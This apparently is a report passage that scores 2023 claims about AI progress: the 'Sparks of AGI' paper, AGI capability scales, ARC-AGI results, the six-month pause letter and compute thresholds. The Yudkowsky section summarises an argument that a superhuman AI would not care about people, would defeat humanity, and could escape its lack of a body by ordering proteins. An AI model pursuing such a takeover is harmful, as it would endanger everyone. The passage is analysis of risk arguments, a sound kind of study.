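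The researchers also chose their own examples. Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that big companies were using the research paper as a vehicle for publicity, and pointed out that the researchers called their own approach subjective and informal in the introduction. Kamar conceded that GPT-4's behaviour was "not always consistent". Bubeck argued that the interesting abilities are hard to benchmark. For example, a film review that differs from the reference answer may be better or worse than it. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4 could do certain things, because one unicorn that the model did not copy is enough to show that it can draw one. But a comparison with human level requires a success rate on tasks chosen in advance, which a collection of striking examples cannot provide.

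Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, raised the problem of training data in a March 2023 essay that Communications of the ACM republished. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was reasoning about a new problem or reproducing something it had been trained on. The group argued that its tasks were too unusual to be online, and the horn test makes simple copying unlikely. Still, the training data presumably included a great deal of code for drawing other things, and without access to it nobody could tell how closely the unicorn code resembled existing examples.

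Marcus also called the claim silly because it set no threshold, and asked whether a calculator or Apple's voice assistant Siri might count as an early and incomplete AGI. However, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" does set a threshold, since its definition of AGI requires human-level reasoning, planning and learning from experience. A calculator has none of these abilities, and GPT-4, according to the paper, lacked the last two. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and settled on "sparks" to catch the imagination of other researchers, which is a poor reason to choose a scientific term.

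Bender went further and said that *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* had never shown that its tests measured intelligence in a language model, since a test that is sound for people can be meaningless for a machine. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper reported interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims".

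### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without the literature on human testing, which already had a definition of it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew directly on that literature in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus, who had complained about the lack of a threshold, is a co-author.

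"A Definition of AGI" takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The paper adapts tests of each ability for AI. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
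| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which matter little to someone who, like Bubeck, thinks a purely digital mind could be generally intelligent. Without those two rows, GPT-4 would score 27 out of 80 (34 percent) and GPT-5 would score 47 (59 percent), so leaving them out changes the results little.

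The table also covers the three abilities in the Microsoft definition. Planning is one of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, and long-term memory storage is close to what the definition meant by learning from experience. GPT-4 scored zero in both rows. The reasoning row also includes theory of mind, which the cat puzzle tests, so GPT-4 earned nothing for that ability, although Bubeck had said he could not tell it from an adult there.

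A score of zero means that GPT-4 earned no credit on these tests, not that it could not reason at all. A model can answer one puzzle about a cat and still fail a harder or longer set. The fine-tuned public model may also have been worse than the one Bubeck used. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary by one of the definition's co-authors and a colleague, describes GPT-4 as struggling with simple logic puzzles and GPT-5 as approaching human fluency on text problems.

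Bender's question about validity applies to this scale too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises it for stating exactly whom the machine must match, but leaves open whether an adapted test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. The scale's weights are also a choice. *A bad definition of AGI* argues that the whole approach misses something that most people have and GPT-5 lacks, but concedes that nobody can yet say precisely what it is.

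This report rates the phrase "early version of AGI" *not scorable*, because it was compatible with almost any level of ability short of full AGI. It rates the firmer claim, that GPT-4 had attained a form of general intelligence and had shown it by reasoning, *too fast*. The evidence for that second verdict is only moderately strong, because it relies on one later scale and on the public model. GPT-5 did not meet Bubeck's own standard for capitalizing the term in 2025 either, since it had not improved in long-term memory storage.

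### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI, a test that the French computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, uses the kind of unfamiliar task that Bubeck's group had to invent by hand. A model sees examples of coloured squares on a grid and must work out the pattern and produce a new grid that completes it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens it to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of human reasoning. Shortly before releasing its reasoning model o3, OpenAI reported that the model did vastly better on ARC-AGI than earlier models. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a breakthrough towards AGI.

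In October 2025 the best models were still below human level, according to Khoja and Hiscott, but perhaps because of weak visual perception. An engineer had enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores dropped sharply. On Raven's matrices, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. Low ARC-AGI scores may therefore have understated how well these models reasoned.

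In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, verified scores on the first version of the test of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In March of that year, it released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, made up of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The best model scored 0.5 percent at first. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

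Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day. The model was the same, but it ran in software that used OpenAI's features for managing what a model keeps in view during a long session. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models, and said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. That caution makes sense, because a model that succeeds where every human does may still be missing something the test does not measure.

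### The case that AGI has already arrived

Some people thought the Microsoft paper's claim was too cautious. The software designer Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" in his public notes. He argues that it will do at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost all short intellectual tasks. Eldan similarly compared it to an above-average adult, although he hesitated over the word "intelligent".

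In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk also alleged that the company had reached AGI with GPT-4. He defined AGI as a machine that, like a human, has intelligence for a wide variety of tasks. Musk had a legal reason to define it that way, because he argued that Microsoft would lose its rights to new OpenAI models once OpenAI achieved AGI.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that no machine can ever qualify as intelligent if people stop accepting each test as soon as a machine passes it. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, hardly anyone treated it as news.

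This is a good argument against inventing a new requirement after the fact. It is weaker against the requirements of memory and learning, because Bubeck said they were missing in the month of GPT-4's release and his paper's definition already included them. Not all the sceptics have changed their position either. Marcus objected to the claim in 2023, and three years after ChatGPT's release he still argued, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, that language models alone will not lead to AGI because their recurring faults are inherent.

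Much of the dispute is about how to classify a system with uneven abilities. Matuschak judges by performance across many short tasks, where GPT-4's strengths outweigh its gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability, so even vast knowledge can't make up for an inability to store new memories. Both are consistent ways to use the word, and the two sides agree on most of the facts about GPT-4. The second standard is more useful for predicting what a system can do in place of a person, because a job that lasts for months will eventually depend on whatever ability is missing. It is also much closer to the Microsoft definition, which required human-level performance in each ability it named.

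### From GPT-4's level to the speed of progress

Bubeck felt that AI was speeding up. As a doctoral student, he had expected a computer to beat people at the board game Go by about the end of the 2010s and to handle language perhaps twenty years later. In his view, the field had instead nearly solved language by the end of that decade. The shorter timetable worried him, but he said it was "not clear whether the acceleration is going to keep going", and he gave no date for the missing pieces.

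Readers who inferred that AGI was close had to add their own assumption that the remaining abilities would come as easily as the first ones. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that this assumption can fail badly. In the 29 months between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. If AGI requires every ability, its date depends on the slowest one to develop, and GPT-4's successes in other areas gave almost no information about that ability.

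Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can close most of the remaining gaps, but continual learning needs a breakthrough as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028. There is little newer evidence on this scale, because the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

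The weaker inference, that much more capable systems would follow within a few years, was borne out by the later climb in the ECI and by GPT-5's score on the new definition, which was more than double GPT-4's. Anyone who took the paper to mean that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 expected it too soon, at least by the paper's definition.

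## The open letter asking for a six-month pause

Many people learned of the Microsoft paper's claim through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014, gave no date in the letter for AGI or any other advance. It called for a six-month pause, which made sense only if AI laboratories were about to do certain things. The beliefs behind that demand were more modest than the letter's tone suggests, and the main one was right.

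### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter, less than two pages long, started from the premise that current AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It described the laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race to build systems that no one, not even their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It raised questions about propaganda, jobs and loss of control, then called on all laboratories to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

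Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for advanced AI that independent experts would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing hardware and make developers liable for harm. It argued that society could hold back a technology, citing human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous.

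The institute justified the timing by quoting OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased compute. The institute replied in the letter, "We agree. That point is now." On this principle, the two differed only about the date, so the letter bears on the speed of progress even though it contains no forecast.

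The letter's premise is hard to score because it leaves out the length of the tasks. GPT-4's exam results support it for short, self-contained tasks, so it was *borne out* for those. For work of ordinary length it was *too fast*, since METR later put GPT-4's 50% time horizon on software tasks at three and a half minutes.

### Who signed

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

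On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter had leaked before its planned release, and people had maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and its website showed 31,810 in August 2026.

The list of prominent signatories includes people who disagreed deeply about AI, so the group is unlikely to have shared a forecast. Among them were Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, and Gary Marcus, who had called the claim of "sparks" silly but signed a letter that cited it. The list also includes three research scientists from Google's laboratory DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI.

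### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

GBH (2023) reported that James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, thought a pause was a good idea but called the letter vague. The letter's threshold was one reason to agree with him. In its 31 March FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some limit.

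The institute did not specify a limit, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so other laboratories would have had to guess what the limit was. Epoch AI has since used the hardware and the length of the training run to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer).

A ban on training needs a measure that can be applied before training starts. Compute is more practical for this than any test of ability, because a laboratory knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use but can test a model only once the model exists.

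Models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability. Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three quarters of GPT-4's compute, yet it scored about one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate is rough, since Epoch inferred it largely from benchmark scores, but a limit set at GPT-4's compute could well have allowed the stronger model.

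OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about three times GPT-4's compute, by Epoch's estimate, but many people found it disappointing when it came out in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch gives no estimate for the reasoning models o1 and o3, because they use so much computation when answering that their scores no longer indicate how much compute went into training them. Training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's power over the six months the institute proposed, but it became less reliable from late 2024.

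Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president, saw part of this problem early. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that developers were using enormous amounts of hardware to compensate for "incredibly lousy software". Because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, he expected that someone would eventually match GPT-4 with far less equipment. A fixed limit on compute would then miss dangerous systems.

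The idea of a compute threshold outlasted the proposed pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* followed on 12 April 2023, and its seven recommendations included regulating access to computational power (Stein-Perlman, *FLI report*, 2023). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either raise such a threshold or deal with a growing number of models.

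### What the demand implied about progress

Anyone who sincerely demanded the pause had to believe that at least one laboratory was already training a system more powerful than GPT-4, or would start by about 22 September 2023. They also had to believe that a six-month pause would help, either because AI would otherwise advance a great deal in that time or because people could use the time to prepare.

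Neither belief involves a date for AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have held both if they thought the next model or two might do serious damage. In the FAQ, the institute wrote that it assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but added that it might be wrong. It defined AGI strictly, as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Because it gave no date and did not say who the "many" were or what they expected, this report rates the assumption *not scorable*.

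The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, fits poorly with a very short timeline because legislation is slow. The European Parliament passed the AI Act only in March 2024, although work on it had begun well before GPT-4. A moratorium is a useful fallback only if the systems it is meant to stop are still many months away, or if a late start is better than none.

The institute also acknowledged in its FAQ that its proposals for governing AI would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said that a pause could help build the political will for them. The choice of six months is therefore weak evidence of how soon the institute expected a catastrophe.

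### Training runs and releases in 2023

Google supplied the evidence for the first belief seven weeks after the date on the letter. At its developer conference on 10 May 2023 (Manyika and Dean, 2023), the company released the language model PaLM 2 and described a successor, Gemini. In the published version of the keynote, Google (2023) said that Gemini was "still in training" and that it already showed abilities with images and other media that no earlier model had.

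Epoch estimates that Google trained the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times GPT-4's figure. So the belief was correct, because at least one laboratory was training a system beyond GPT-4 during the proposed pause, by the measure the institute had suggested.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that an earlier draft of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. Even if he was right, the draft was correct that other companies in the industry were developing more powerful models that spring.

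Someone who looked only at released products could easily have concluded that the pause would have stopped nothing. By 22 September 2023, no laboratory had released a model that Epoch estimates used more training compute than GPT-4. PaLM 2 is not on Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

That conclusion doesn't account for the delay between training and release. OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, seven months after confirming that training was under way. A training ban starting in March would have had little effect on what customers could buy by September, but would have changed what was available that winter and the following year.

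Still, more compute did not immediately bring much more ability, as the nearly flat ECI record up to February 2024 shows. After the crisis on OpenAI's board in November 2023, Lawfare contributors wrote that the coming year would probably bring more models "similar to GPT-4", trained with record amounts of compute. This was accurate for early 2024 but much too cautious for the end of that year, when OpenAI had its first reasoning models. Readers who took the letter to mean that a far stronger model was months away overestimated the pace of progress, though the letter's call for a pause did not depend on that expectation.

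### How much six months was worth

No pause took place, so the belief that six months would help is *not scorable*. The amount the best models improved in six months varied widely over the period. The ECI record rose by an average of about 0.6 points every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It rose by an average of about 7.7 points every six months between o1-preview and GPT-5, almost thirteen times as much.

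METR's time horizon also barely moved in the months of the proposed pause. At its later pace of one doubling about every 109 days, the 184 days from 22 March to 22 September would have brought growth by a factor of

2^(184/109) ≈ 3.2

The institute asked for a pause during the part of the period when frontier models were improving most slowly. The pause could still have served its purpose. If every developer had stopped for six months, later models might also have arrived later, giving regulators more time before the rapid progress of late 2024. But developers could have spent the pause buying chips and planning larger runs, and then made up some of the delay. Nobody can tell from the record which effect would have been larger.

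### The models that passed GPT-4

As of June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted more than 30 models trained at what it calls the scale of GPT-4. The count includes every model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which is less than half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

The detailed list contains 33 models, including GPT-4. Fourteen have higher estimates than GPT-4, and one of these, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Nine have lower estimates, and Mistral Large 2 has the same estimate as GPT-4. Epoch gives no figure for the other eight, which include three video generators. The table shows GPT-4 and seven of the fourteen models with higher estimates.

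| Model | Announced | Estimated compute (10^25 FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 46 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | 7.1 |

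When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo's apparent 5 percent lead over GPT-4 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the first model with a clear lead. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, while those for Llama 3.1 and Grok-3 are firmer because Epoch had more direct information about their training.

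The laboratories built larger systems, as the institute had assumed, but took almost two years to make a large jump in scale. Until Grok-3, no released model on the list had much more than twice GPT-4's estimated compute. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from better methods at a similar scale. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have stopped several important models that year, but they would have exceeded it only narrowly, and a developer might have stayed just below it and lost little.

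### Why people signed

Signing the letter was weak evidence that someone believed in a short timeline for AI. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe.

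Some signatories had little sympathy for the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he signed because the main signatories were famous enough to give the letter a public impact.

All the respondents agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and most wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators because he did not expect a thousand signatures alone to change anything. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed a little but admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would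 let a group of researchers stop them.

James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was among the few who signed mainly because of the risk of extinction. He considered any system stronger than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, and argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was too much. His argument does not depend on when AGI will arrive, or even on its arrival being likely.

The study has clear limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed. The institute had approached the early signatories in person, while many later ones signed after seeing the headlines and may have had other reasons. The questionnaire asked whether AGI was likely "within a lifetime", a span too long to distinguish someone who expected it in 2026 from someone who expected it in 2070. Still, the interviews show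 that not everyone who signed believed AGI was close.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he, too, was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He thought many had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. He gave this account six months after the letter, when it was obvious that the laboratories had not stopped, so hindsight may have influenced it. But it agrees with what the early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec in the spring, which makes it more credible.

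In the same interview, Tegmark himself called it quite likely that AGI was very close, and cited a forecast of 2026. The letter and its promoters should be scored separately, because someone could support the pause without expecting AGI that soon.

### Objections and replies

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argued that focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. According to the institute, she also thought companies were overhyping their products. OpenAI's bar exam percentile supports this view. The Future of Life Institute replied that it was deeply concerned about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, had supported laws against them, and saw no need to choose between addressing these and long-term risks. The two aims are compatible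 in principle, but Myers West was worried about limited political attention.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, blamed the race on the letter's own side, specifically on longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres argued that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, persuaded billionaires to fund it, and then become frightened by how fast it was progressing. Emily Bender agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but thought longtermists misunderstood how language models work. A paper she co-wrote was first on the institute's list of research showing the risks of AI.

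The institute responded to the complaint that it was feeding hype by saying that AGI was the stated goal of many laboratories and that no law of nature ruled it out. It added that people who still thought AGI was hype had other reasons to worry, because AI systems were becoming more powerful and malicious users could already exploit them. This reply is sound but limited. The case for pausing the next training run depends on what the next model can do, and Torres could be right about who started the race even if progress was fast.

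BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors, as Fortune (2023) reported in July. BCS was right that the pause was unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute's answer to the second objection, at least for rival countries, was that six months was too short for them to catch up. Later releases give this some support. The Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-4 in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4, and Epoch estimates its compute at a little over half of GPT-4's. Even American companies took most of a year to match OpenAI.

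The institute also had a precedent for a voluntary halt. Scientists had stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A 1975 conference at Asilomar in California then agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that halt did not mainly involve companies competing for a huge market. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because AI companies did not trust one another to keep to it.

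Musk was the easiest signatory to criticize. Grimmelmann called his signature "deeply hypocritical" because of how hard his car company Tesla had fought against accountability for its self-driving software. By July 2023 Musk had also launched his own AI company, xAI. It later trained Grok-3, which has the highest compute estimate on Epoch's list, about 22 times GPT-4's. Readers can learn a good deal from this about Musk and the pressure to compete, but not whether the letter's premise was true.

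### The institute's reviews after six and twelve months

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute credited the letter with starting a global debate about AI risk but said much remained to be done. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it cited hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said the companies acknowledged that a pause might be necessary but would not say when or how one might happen.

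Several signatories added statements. Marcus, the most critical, complained of a lot of talk, many photo opportunities and no new laws. He also wrote that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came closest to a forecast, warning that people might lose control of the planet "within a few years" unless they acted. Because he said only that this might happen, the warning can't be refuted by the end of 2025. Tegmark, asked whether AI had advanced faster or slower than he expected since March, answered "about as expected". The best models had hardly improved on Epoch's index in those months.

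By March 2024, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, 28 countries had endorsed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. But in the second review, *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in infrastructure for larger models. He concluded that regulation had made progress but the technology had advanced faster.

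The claim about investment is compatible with little improvement in the best models that year, because money spent on chips and buildings takes time to produce results. The comparison with regulation is more doubtful. Governments had done more about AI in those twelve months than in any earlier year, while the ECI record had risen by about one point. Aguirre's prediction about the next generation was borne out. He wrote that developers did not know what new abilities it would have, only that they would be greater than those of existing systems, "and perhaps much greater". The ECI record rose by about nine points in the following six months, mostly with o1-preview.

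## Calls to halt large training runs indefinitely

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the six-month pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He gave no date for superhuman AI or extinction, though the article sounds more like a prediction of imminent catastrophe than most texts from that spring.

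### The argument

Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, not with the pause letter's "human-competitive" systems. He thought nobody could predict where the dangerous thresholds lay, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like the conditions of 2023, the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. He argued that such an AI would not care about people, because nobody knew how to build that concern into a system of numbers that its own makers could not interpret. It would also win any conflict with humans, which he compared to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. Lacking a body would not hold it back for long, since it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.

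Yudkowsky thought survival was possible in principle, but that it would require careful preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI. The field had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought solving safety could easily take at least half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the safety research, and DeepMind, according to Yudkowsky, had no plan.

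A halt makes sense if safety would take longer to solve than superhuman AI would take to build. The estimated thirty years of safety work, starting in 2023, would end in 2053, so even someone who expected superhuman AI as late as 2045 could have accepted the whole argument. To want the halt immediately, that person would also have to think that a dangerous system might come sooner than expected, or that stopping would get harder with time.

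### Enforcement and the two clarifications

Yudkowsky wanted the halt to have no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. He considered an exception for AI that solves problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and thought allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

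Some readers took this as a call for violence. On 30 March, Yudkowsky replied that every law ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that he had been open about the downside of his proposal so that people could argue about it. The next day he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous datacentre by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

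Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. A reader of the reposted article objected that no treaty had authorised that strike and that international law did not permit it. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

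Yudkowsky wanted the cap on training compute to fall over the years because he expected more efficient algorithms to achieve the same results with less. Claude 3 Opus supported this expectation within a year, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of its training compute. A cap on training would not have limited the compute that reasoning models use when they answer, but closing the clusters would have.

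### Which claims can be scored

| Claim in the article | What would settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone | Someone building it | Not scorable |
| Making such AI safe could take 30 years or more | A solution well before 2053, or none by then | Not scorable |
| A young child in 2023 may not live to grow up | Events up to the mid-2030s | Not scorable |
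| If GPT-5 is as big a step as GPT-4, nobody can say it is "probably not self-aware" | The size of the step and a test for self-awareness | Not scorable |
| The same ability will need less training compute | Later models that match GPT-4 with less | Borne out |

Yudkowsky comes closest to giving a date in the passage about the child. Two days after GPT-4's release, his partner emailed him that a little girl had lost a tooth on the day the model did so well on standardised tests, and that it was "all going too fast". Yudkowsky wrote that insiders were grieving over such moments because they thought the child would not get the chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so this suggests a horizon of ten or twelve years. Privately, he evidently expected much less time than the three decades his argument allowed for. But he gave no probability, and superhuman AI in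 2034 would have been compatible with either rapid progress or very little up to 2025.

Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-5 was about self-awareness, not extinction. He thought GPT-4 was probably just imitating talk of self-awareness from its training data, but wrote that after another step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nobody would know whether the model was self-aware. The ECI gives a rough measure of the size of such a step. Even an exact match would not show whether the model was self-aware, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody has a reliable test for self-awareness in a machine.

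### Why survival so far settles little

Through December 2025, nobody had built the kind of AI that the extinction claim is about. Even GPT-5 was well short of human level on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. People who accepted the claim and people who rejected it therefore expected the same thing for those years, namely that humanity would still be there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact:

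new odds = old odds × P(survival | claim true) / P(survival | claim false)

If no superhuman AI has been built, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. Someone who gave the claim odds of nine to one in 2023, or a sceptic who gave it one to nine, therefore had no reason to change those odds merely because everyone was still alive. Only people who had also predicted superhuman AI by 2025 had an error to correct, which was the date.

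This can make the claim look empty, since no year of survival counts against it. Yudkowsky answers this complaint in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue from March 2024. A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, points out that everyone so far has got back 144 percent after two years. His critic expects a collapse but cannot say whether it will come within the next two years, so the spokesman calls the warning unfalsifiable. The critic replies that the theory that a coin always lands heads has an even chance of being refuted on the first toss, while no single toss can refute the theory that the coin is fair. That does not make "always heads" the better theory. Similarly, someone who runs towards a cliff may or may not have fallen after five seconds, but that uncertainty is no reason to believe that people can fly.

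Yudkowsky is right that a belief can be hard to refute and still be true, but the spokesman in his essay is an easy opponent. One reader who later reviewed the essay could find nobody who had made the spokesman's argument about AI in 2024.

The extinction claim rules out a world in which people live alongside a superhuman AI built with current methods. To keep the claim testable, its supporters have to define "superhuman" in advance. Otherwise they can always say that no superhuman AI has been built yet. By 2026 this was a practical problem, because GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup, yet the newest models still did badly at work that called for judgment. A model that beat people in every area, including strategy and deception, would be a fair test, and if people survived alongside it, that would begin to count against the claim.

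### The Statement on AI Risk and PauseAI

Two months after Yudkowsky's article, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date or probability and did not call for a halt to training.

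The statement is *not scorable* because a signatory needed only to think that the risk was too large to ignore, just as governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said at the time that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", which does not suggest that he thought extinction was months away. Three company leaders signed the statement and went on training larger models, which also shows that people could share Yudkowsky's fear without accepting his remedy. They had to believe either that safety research could keep up or that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

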